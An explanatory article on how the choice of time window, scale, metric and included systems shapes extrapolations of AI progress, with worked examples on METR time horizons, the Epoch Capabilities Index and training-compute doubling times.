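# How time windows, scales and choice of measure produce opposing forecasts of AI progress

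## How past AI results are turned into a forecast

Trend extrapolation is one of the main methods for forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster collects dated results, plots one number for each AI system, fits a line or curve to the points, and extends it into the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, notes that similar methods have worked reasonably well in neighbouring fields. Its example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The review also notes that the method's main weakness is that it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

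Forecasters can use this method without a theory of how AI works, but they have to make several choices about data and curves. Forecasters who made different choices have concluded from nearly the same results that progress is speeding up, holding steady or stalling.

### What forecasters plot

Forecasts most often use four quantities. **Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is an input, so it does not directly measure what the finished system can do. Forecasters track it because performance has tended to improve in a regular way as compute and data grow. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading systems has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, though a well-known 2018 estimate by the company OpenAI was much higher.

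**Benchmark accuracy** is the percentage of questions that a system answers correctly on a fixed test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, and several systems had passed 86% by 2024. Human experts score about 90%. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, benchmarks eventually reach what researchers call saturation, when strong systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Scores near zero also fail to separate systems. In Epoch's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on a mock version of a competition mathematics exam. The first test was almost too easy for GPT-4 and the second far too hard, so neither distinguishes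 it well from systems of similar ability.

**Time horizon** replaces the percentage with a length of time. It is the time people take to complete tasks that researchers predict an AI system will complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies on past data, takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They estimated the lengths of the remaining tasks. They then ran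 each AI system about eight times on every task and recorded whether it succeeded.

The next step is to fit a curve of success against task length. Write L for the length of a task and p for the probability that a given system completes it. The curve is

p = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ L)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the record of successes and failures. β governs how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

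Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than h, which gives σ(−1.2), or a 23% chance of success. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter and gives 77%. The same formula gives the horizon at any other probability. For 80%, the expression inside σ must equal ln 4, or 1.39, so the task must be 2.3 doublings shorter than h, or about 12 minutes. This fivefold gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

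METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

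Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the calculation of a system's time horizon does not use its release date. So if horizons grow exponentially over the years, that growth is a pattern in the results and not a product of the formula.

The **Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** is Epoch AI's score that combines many benchmarks into one scale with arbitrary units. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. A raw exam mark depends on both, so 80% on an easy exam may show less ability than 50% on a hard one. Item response theory separates them by assuming that the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the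 answers at once. The method can compare two people who never sat the same exam, provided enough other people sat both.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this idea with AI systems as the test takers and whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

score = σ(α · (C − D)).

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks.

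The data don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. For instance, adding ten to every C and every D leaves each predicted score unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points by convention, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum. Each update refits everything jointly, so old scores can change. GPT-4's score rose from 125.7 to 126.2 between two of Epoch's published datasets.

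METR's time horizon is closely related to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Nguyen and Fithian describe time horizon as an application of item response theory that uses the time a task takes humans as a proxy for its difficulty. This gives it units that are easy to understand. The ECI doesn't use human times, so its units are less intuitive, but it can include many benchmarks on which nobody has timed a human. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

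### Fitting the line

Forecasters usually want to know how fast the leading edge is moving, so they seldom fit a trend to every system. They use a frontier series, which includes only systems that were the best, or largest, on record when released. For example, OpenAI's o1 entered Epoch AI's frontier series in December 2024 with an ECI of 142.7. It is a reasoning model, a system trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came out a month later with an ECI of 139.7 and did not qualify.

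For a quantity that grows by multiplication, such as training compute or time horizon, the standard fit is

log y = a + b·t.

Here y is the quantity, t is the date, and log is the natural logarithm. The logarithm turns repeated multiplication into repeated addition, so growth at a constant percentage rate becomes a straight line. The intercept a is the value of log y at date zero, and the slope b is the growth rate. Ordinary least squares, the usual fitting method, finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line.

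Two results follow from the equation. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at the fitted rate. Since y doubles whenever log y rises by ln 2 (about 0.693), it equals

doubling time = ln 2 / b.

Fourfold growth a year, for example, means b = ln 4 and a doubling time of six months, while sixfold growth means about 4.6 months. To find the date at which the trend reaches some target Y, put Y into the equation and solve for t:

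t = (log Y − a) / b.

Epoch AI fits a straight line to ECI scores without taking their logarithm, and finds that the frontier of reasoning models has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. The last system in that fit dates from June 2026, and the extended line reaches about 170 at the start of 2027. Because the trend is linear, its rate is given in points per year rather than as a doubling time.

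### A worked example

The following five systems are invented. Each was the best on record when it came out, and t counts years from 1 January 2024.

| Release | t | Time horizon (minutes) | ln of horizon | Horizon on the fitted line (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 0 | 4 | 1.386 | 4.2 |
| July 2024 | 0.5 | 9 | 2.197 | 8.3 |
| January 2025 | 1 | 15 | 2.708 | 16.3 |
| July 2025 | 1.5 | 35 | 3.555 | 32.0 |
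| January 2026 | 2 | 60 | 4.094 | 63.0 |

The average of t is 1 and the average of the logarithms is 2.788. The slope is b = 3.387 / 2.5 = 1.355 per year, where 3.387 is the sum of each point's deviation from the average date times its deviation from the average logarithm, and 2.5 is the sum of the squared date deviations. The line passes through the averages, so a = 2.788 − 1.355 = 1.433. The doubling time is 0.693 / 1.355 = 0.51 years, or a little over six months.

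The target here is a horizon of one working month, which Kwa and colleagues also use and count as 167 hours. That is 10,020 minutes, which has a logarithm of 9.212. The crossing date is (9.212 − 1.433) / 1.355 = 5.74 years after the start of 2024, or late September 2029.

The five points span about four doublings, and the forecast depends on seven more that nobody has observed. The date is therefore less certain than its precision and the line's close fit suggest.

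### Why the growth rate matters most

A small difference in slope becomes a large difference in the forecast. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every seven months doubles about 5.1 times (36/7) and grows about 35-fold. One that doubles every four months doubles nine times and grows 512-fold. If a system has a one-hour horizon today, its successor in three years would have a horizon of about 35 hours, less than a working week, at the slower rate and 512 hours, about three working months, at the faster one.

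Errors in the level of the line, meaning how capable today's systems are, shift the forecast date far less than errors in its slope. An early version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues starts from o1, with a measured horizon of 39 minutes, and assumes a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon is then about eight doublings away and arrives 4.8 years after o1. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the wait would grow by 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half the measured value, the wait would grow by one doubling, or 0.6 years.

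### The choices behind the line

The arithmetic leaves almost no room for disagreement, so forecasts differ mostly because of choices the forecaster makes beforehand. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software industry, illustrates all of these choices. It extends METR's trend to horizons of 8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours, using two windows (a window is the span of dates whose data go into the fit), one starting in 2019 and the other in 2023. The choice of window matters, since METR (2026) reports a doubling time of about 196 days for a window starting in 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023 and 89 days for one starting in 2024.

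The study includes only frontier systems and leaves out any with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, because METR considers measurements beyond that length unreliable with its current tasks. It fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which assumes a constant growth rate. Another curve through the same points could bend upwards or flatten out.

The last choice is which quantity to measure, and the study uses both the 50% and the 80% horizon. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, the two grow at almost the same rate, doubling about every seven months. The 80% horizon is around five times shorter, so its line reaches any given target about 16 months later.

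## How the start and end dates change the growth rate

Moving the start of the window can produce very different growth rates from the same dataset. METR's doubling time, for instance, falls by more than half when the fit starts in 2024 instead of 2019. Some of that gap probably reflects a real speedup. The rest comes from the arithmetic of line fitting and from the tasks METR used.

### Why the ends of a window count most

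Write t_i for the release date of system i, y_i for the logarithm of its horizon, and t̄ and ȳ for the two averages. The least-squares slope is

b = Σ (t_i − t̄)(y_i − ȳ) / Σ (t_j − t̄)².

The date deviations t_i − t̄ add up to zero, so the terms in ȳ cancel. That leaves

b = Σ w_i · y_i, where w_i = (t_i − t̄) / Σ (t_j − t̄)².

The slope is therefore a weighted sum of the data, and the weights depend only on the dates. A system released on the average date has a weight of zero, and weights grow in size with distance from that date. They are negative for early systems and positive for late ones, so raising a late point steepens the line and raising an early point flattens it.

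For the five invented systems in the worked example, the weights are −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. If the last system had a horizon of 120 minutes instead of 60, the logarithm of its horizon would rise by 0.693. The slope would then rise by 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.277, and the doubling time would fall from 6.1 months to 5.1. The forecast date for month-long tasks would move from late September 2029 to early November 2028. Doubling the middle system's horizon instead would leave the slope unchanged but raise the whole line slightly, making the date about five weeks earlier.

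Statisticians call this pull leverage. For a straight-line fit, the leverage of point i is

1/n + (t_i − t̄)² / Σ (t_j − t̄)²,

where n is the number of points. It is 0.6 for the first and last systems in the example and 0.2 for the middle one. In other words, raising the last point by one unit raises the fitted line at that date by 0.6 units. In a well-known fit to training compute, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero held such a position at the end of the window.

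METR's data show the same effect. Kwa and colleagues estimate a horizon of 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. Those two systems alone imply a doubling time of about 190 days, while the fit to all the frontier systems in between gives 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

The weights also add up to zero, so if every horizon is too high by the same factor, the error adds the same amount to every y_i and drops out of the slope. Kwa and colleagues rely on this when they express more confidence in the trend than in any one system's horizon. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI systems, so a batch of unusually easy tasks raises all the estimates together. The error doesn't cancel when it affects early and late systems differently.

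### Short windows are noisy and long ones mix regimes

The uncertainty of a slope depends on the same sum of squared date deviations. If the points scatter around the line with a typical error s, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the slope is

SE(b) = s / √Σ (t_j − t̄)².

For n evenly spaced releases over a window of T years, the sum of the squared deviations of the release dates from their mean is roughly nT²/12. Halving the window at the same rate of releases halves n and quarters T², so the sum shrinks eightfold and the standard error of the growth rate grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

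The shortest windows contain only two systems, and the growth rate comes from a straight line between them. The blog *AGI Progress Journal* compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at 394 minutes (6.6 hours), with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 56 days later, at 870 minutes. That implies a doubling time of 49 days, which the blog took as a sign of a specific breakthrough at Anthropic. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure on 3 March 2026, and two days later the published estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the lower limit was below the blog's figure for GPT-5.2.

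One-year windows are better, but the growth rates they give are still unstable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) puts the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Kwa and colleagues get 143 days for systems from 2024 alone, much shorter than Greenblatt's 185.

A long window has less noise, but it can average over two periods that had different growth rates. Imagine a horizon that doubles every eight months for four years and then every four months for two. Growth at any moment raises every later point, so its influence on the fitted slope is the sum of the weights of those later points. That sum is largest in the middle of the window and falls to zero at both ends. With many evenly spaced releases, the earlier period gets a share of

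3u² − 2u³,

where u is the fraction of the window that it fills. Here u is two thirds, so the earlier period gets 74% of the weight and the later one 26%. The fit then gives a doubling time of about 6.4 months, a rate at which the horizon never grew. One year after the change, when u was four fifths, the same method would have given 7.2 months. A long window is slow to register a recent acceleration, and equally slow to register a slowdown.

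### METR's doubling times by start date

METR published two sets of doubling times in January 2026, when it replaced its original tasks with a revised suite called Time Horizon 1.1. Figures in brackets are 95% intervals, where METR gave them.

| Start of window | Original suite, 170 tasks (days) | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
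| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

On the original suite, the shorter window gives a noisier estimate. The interval spans about 31% of the estimate for the 2019 window and about 50% for the 2023 window. METR gave no interval for the 2024 window, where the uncertainty should be larger still because the revised suite covered only 11 frontier systems in all and the 2024 window leaves out the GPT-4 versions of 2023.

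These intervals also omit a major source of uncertainty, the choice of start date. METR computes them by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the attempts at them, so they show how the estimate might change with other tasks of the same kind. The interval for the 2019 window, 162 to 223 days, excludes all the estimates in the table for windows that start in 2024.

Moving the end of the long window has had less effect. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days using systems up to the spring of 2025, and the estimate on the original suite was 195.8 days using systems up to that November. Seven more months of rapid progress shortened the estimate by only 11 days, because GPT-2 and its immediate successors still limited how steep the fitted line could be.

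The best start date for a forecast depends on whether the recent pace will last. Supporters of a late start argue that companies now build systems differently. Since 2024 companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and learns from its scores, so results from 2019 may be a poor guide to how quickly that method improves. In early 2026 one forecaster argued from the same expansion that progress would probably return to the older, slower rate in 2026 or 2027, because companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly only while it was a small part of their computing budgets. Both sides accepted that growth had been faster since 2024, but they disagreed about the cause, and choosing a different window cannot resolve that disagreement.

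### How new tasks moved the slope

In the 2023 window, METR's revised task suite shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The tasks it removed or updated generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a system could exploit. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

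The revision made the trend steeper because it lowered the estimates for older systems and raised them for newer ones. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for a later version fell by 57%. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, from 289 to 320. Measured growth between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 rose from about 54-fold to about 91-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also switched to different software for running the tests, which accounted for a relatively small share of the changes.

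The growth rate measured from 2019 barely changed, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem. METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning them on the new tasks, so the three earliest points are identical in both fits. The first GPT-4 is also much nearer the middle of that window, where a lower estimate hardly changes the slope. In the 2023 window it is the first point, so it affects the slope a great deal.

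METR notes that the new 131-day figure falls within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. It adds that this interval describes the variation to expect from an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap heavily. The shift from 165 days to 131 is therefore larger than one would expect from changing only some of the tasks.

The start date also determines which task lengths the trend covers. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier systems' horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so a window that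 opens in those years includes some growth that required less improvement in ability.

The easy stretch can't explain all of the recent fast growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025, with a time horizon of about an hour, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later. The time horizon doubled roughly every 97 days across task lengths where longer tasks are harder.

Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the growth rate. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, though it often rests on a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An untested possibility is that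 METR's more skilled testers took the harder tasks, which would make the times for long tasks too short and the measured growth too slow.

### Forecasting month-long tasks

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and expected AI systems to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. The current version of their paper gives a slightly wider range, from mid-2028 to mid-2031. When they fitted only the data from 2024 and 2025, the expected date was about 2.5 years earlier.

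A time horizon takes 7.4 doublings to grow from one hour to 167 hours. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, that would take until spring 2029 if each doubling takes 207 days, or until May 2027 if each takes 109 days.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from a horizon of one hour, a seven-month doubling time predicts a horizon of about 3 hours after that gap, and a 109-day doubling time predicts about 9. METR measured about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that includes the 9-hour prediction but not the 3-hour one.

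The comparison makes the 109-day rate look more accurate than it should, because METR calculated that rate from data running to November 2025, which a forecaster in February 2025 didn't have. The 143-day rate that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 systems better represents what a short window could have shown at the time. It gives a forecast of a little over 5 hours, which is closer to the result than the long window's forecast but still too low by a factor of about two.

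The task suite also changed in between. The revision raised the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting point, only from 56 to 60 minutes, but it raised the estimates for some later systems much more, including GPT-5's by 55%. If it raised the estimate for Opus 4.6 by the same percentage, the old suite would have given about 7.7 hours, which is still more than twice what the seven-month trend predicted.

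### A forecast for the end of 2026

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, had to choose between these rates in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for the possibility that the recent, faster rate would continue and raised her median forecast to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th around 40.

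In February, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours. Counted in doublings, that was more than half the distance from five hours to Cotra's median forecast, with ten months to go. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, withdrew the forecast on 5 March and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, given its wide interval, and based her revision partly on results for individual tasks. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She also pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, very precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

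Her January forecast was based more on the long window than on the short one. Her March guess is close to what the short window alone implies, since going from 12 hours in early February to 100 hours by the end of December requires a doubling about every 108 days.

### A doubling time of one month

A more extreme forecast followed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a larger system, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from public and internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. On Anthropic's scale, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. A gain of that size had previously taken around six months.

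Anthropic estimated how much the trend had steepened by fitting separate slopes before and after a chosen system. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.86) with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of 4.28) with the break at Opus 4.6. Moving the break one frontier system later more than doubled the second slope. Mythos Preview was the only system after Opus 4.6, so its score alone determined the slope after that break.

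One commentator applied a threefold speed-up, near the middle of that range, to time horizons. Horizons had recently been doubling about every three months, so they would now double every month. The commentator also converted the jump in the index into 2.86 doublings, which put the horizon of Mythos Preview at 87 hours, up from 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Seven more doublings by the end of 2026 would bring the horizon to about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

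The commentator presented this as a hypothetical and didn't consider it likely. The scores came from reading a graph by eye, and Anthropic could easily have announced the system somewhat earlier or later, which would have changed the slope. The jump might also have come from a one-off increase in the size of the model, after which progress would slow again. The score of Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, supported that possibility. It was 1.0 points above the line through Anthropic's earlier systems, within the usual scatter, while Mythos Preview's was 5.8 points above it.

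Later systems suggest a milder acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR studied AI research at Anthropic in November 2026 and found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different sets of systems and found that a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the points well. With so few systems after the jump, it is hard to tell a one-time jump from a lasting change in slope. Formal tests for a break in the trend try to address this problem.

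### The 16-hour ceiling and METR's new tasks

By the spring of 2026, METR had few tasks hard enough to measure the best systems. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR estimates a system's horizon from the task lengths at which it goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, and a system that solves most of the longest tasks has few failures to show where that happens. The longest tasks are also the least well measured, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

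Dropping every system above the 16-hour ceiling, as a careful reader of METR's notice might, removes the most recent frontier systems and in effect moves the window's end date earlier. It also biases the fitted growth rate downward. If two systems appear in the same month with horizons of 12 and 30 hours, only the weaker one stays in the data. The last points in the window are then too low on average, and these points affect the slope most. In mid-2026, METR had no published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, so those systems were missing too.

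METR has since extended its task suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents an updated time-horizon chart. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, almost the same as the 109 days that the original suite gave for the window from 2024.

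The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so the level of the horizons is less certain than their growth rate. Cotra had doubted that longer tasks would solve the problem. Most month-long software projects break into smaller pieces that people can work on in parallel, so a system that can handle each piece might complete the whole project without being more capable. In that case, horizons measured in one person's working time could rise sharply once they pass a few weeks.

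Taken at face value, a working week is about 40 hours. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, a seven-month doubling time predicts 8 hours by 20 November 2026, a 109-day doubling time predicts 56 hours, and the revised suite's 89-day doubling time predicts about 140 hours. The 109-day rate comes closest to 40 hours, and the expected return to the older, slower pace hadn't appeared by then. With about six weeks of the year left, 40 hours is at the top of the range Cotra gave in January and well short of the 100 hours she guessed in March. The one-month doubling time would have required around 10,000 hours.

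A month-long horizon is about two doublings beyond a working week. If each doubling takes 110 days, frontier systems would reach it in July 2027, close to the date projected from the 2024–25 data. Even if growth returned to one doubling every seven months, they would reach it in early 2028, before the earliest date in the range that Kwa and colleagues first published.

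## Which systems count: the dispute over growth in training compute

METR's chart covers a few dozen systems that all attempted the same kinds of task. Records of training compute cover hundreds of systems built for unrelated purposes, so a forecaster first has to decide which of them belong in the trend. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers with overlapping lists of systems estimated doubling times of 3.4 months, 5.7 months, 9.9 months and more than two years. They used different time windows, but much of the disagreement came from a few game-playing systems that DeepMind trained in 2017.

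### Four readings of the same record

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plotted 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. OpenAI's researchers chose results that were "relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time" and came with enough information to estimate that compute. The best-fitting line had a doubling time of 3.4 months. The endpoints alone give almost the same figure, since AlphaGo Zero used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 18 doublings in 61 months. The researchers thought the trend could last several more years and warned against confidence that it would stop soon. In 2019 they added older systems and found a doubling time of about two years between 1959 and 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law.

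In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer systems to OpenAI's data and concluded that growth had stalled almost immediately after OpenAI described it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports the central comparison, which is that GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Compute therefore doubled less than once in 31 months, whereas a 3.4-month doubling time would have produced nine doublings.

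In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) wrote instead that the 3.4-month doubling time had continued more or less uninterrupted over the same years, from AlexNet to GPT-3. Their trend line implied that the largest system would need about 20,000 petaFLOPS-days when GPT-3 came out. (A petaFLOPS-day is roughly 10²⁰ operations, the number a computer performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.) GPT-3 used about 3,600, which put it 5.5-fold below the line, or around eight months behind the trend. That gap looks small on a chart that spans a 600,000-fold increase.

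Both descriptions fit the data because AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend line. Extending Lohn and Musser's line back to October 2017 gives about 35 petaFLOPS-days, and AlphaGo Zero used roughly 50 times that. Lyzhov measured from AlphaGo Zero to a point somewhat below the line, so the comparison showed almost no growth.

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022, eight times as many as OpenAI, and dropped a few with unusually low compute. They divided the history into three eras:

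- In the Pre Deep Learning Era, before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months.
- In the Deep Learning Era, from 2010, it doubled every 5.7 months for what they call regular-scale systems, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 9.0 months.
- In the Large-Scale Era, from late 2015, companies also trained a separate group of systems with 10 to 100 times more compute, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo. Compute in this group doubled every 9.9 months, with an interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months. The group had only 16 members.

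The size of the dataset doesn't explain why these rates are slower than OpenAI's. When Sevilla and colleagues kept only the systems from OpenAI's time window, training compute for the remaining 31 doubled every 3.7 months.

### How one outlier can steepen one line and flatten the next

In the dataset behind the three eras, AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used about 22 times as much compute as any earlier system. AlphaGo Zero roughly doubled that in October, and no system passed it until August 2021. By these estimates GPT-3 used slightly less compute than AlphaGo Zero, while by Lyzhov's it used 1.5 times as much. Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. OpenAI's chart leaves out AlphaGo Master, but its last two points are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

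An unusually high data point makes a fitted trend line steeper if it comes at the end of the period and flatter if it comes at the start. In an invented example, training compute doubles exactly every six months and one system comes out each year for nine years, but the fifth system uses 16 times as much compute as the trend implies.

| Systems in the fit | Position of the outlier | Fitted doubling time (months) |
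|---|---|---|
| First five | Last | 4.3 |
| Last five | First | 10 |
| All nine | Middle | 6 |
| Record holders from the fifth system on | First | 13 |

A forecaster who uses the first five systems sees very fast growth, and one who uses the last five sees a sharp slowdown, though the underlying rate never changes. The slowdown looks even worse in a series of record holders, which excludes the sixth and seventh systems because they don't beat the outlier.

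The real data follow this pattern, but the outliers account for only part of the slowdown. In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with more than three times as many compute estimates, looking at systems that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. After 2018, the training compute of this group grew 3.3-fold a year with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in the data and 4.2-fold without them. In both cases, growth had been faster before 2018. Epoch tentatively suggests that researchers could scale up quickly at first because early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, but that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips.

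The outliers also affect trends that cover every notable system. Across all the systems in their dataset, Sevilla and colleagues found that compute doubled every 3.7 months up to AlphaZero and every 4.5 months afterwards, but a single line through the whole period gives a doubling time of 5.7 months. The single line is less steep than either part because the first part's line ends near 10²¹ FLOP and the second's starts near 5 × 10¹⁹, a 20-fold drop. Without the large-scale systems, the drop is only about fivefold.

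### Rules for choosing the systems

Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale group by eye, marking the systems on the chart that seemed to follow a new trend. They then looked for a numerical threshold that reproduced their selection and settled on 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems of about the same date, on a logarithmic scale.

They acknowledge the weakness of this method, calling the choice intuitive and its justification *post hoc*, and they write that they are not confident in the distinction between the two groups. They name 13 systems, including DALL-E and Megatron-LM, that could reasonably go in either group, and note that the slower growth of such a small group might be noise. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 enlarges the group from 20 systems to 32 and lengthens its doubling time from 10.3 months to 11.6. If there really are two groups, the growth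 rate therefore changes fairly little with the threshold, but this check can't establish whether there are two.

They argue for two groups on the grounds that a single trend failed after 2017 and that companies had begun spending far more on some projects. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These figures support a break in spending, but they also suggest that AlphaGo Zero was unusual even among large-scale systems.

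Keeping only record holders avoids a subjective grouping, but it gives outliers more influence. Sevilla and colleagues advise caution with such trends for that reason. With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, they had seven record holders between 2016 and 2022. Removing the two left nine, because four systems that the Go programs had kept out now qualified. The doubling time fell from 8.5 months to 7.5, and the points lay much closer to the line. (The text of the paper gives a doubling time of one year with the two systems included, which doesn't match the 8.5 months in its table.)

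*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) used a looser version of this rule, which admits systems that come within 10% of the previous record, and found that growth had slowed after about 2017. Epoch AI considers that rule more sensitive to outliers than its own, which keeps the ten largest systems at each date. Under Epoch's rule, a giant system takes only one of the ten places. Growth between 2010 and May 2024 varied only from 5.15-fold to 5.44-fold a year across cut-offs from the top five to the top twenty. Epoch AI's separate analysis of growth since 2018 also gave similar results for start years from 2017 to 2019.

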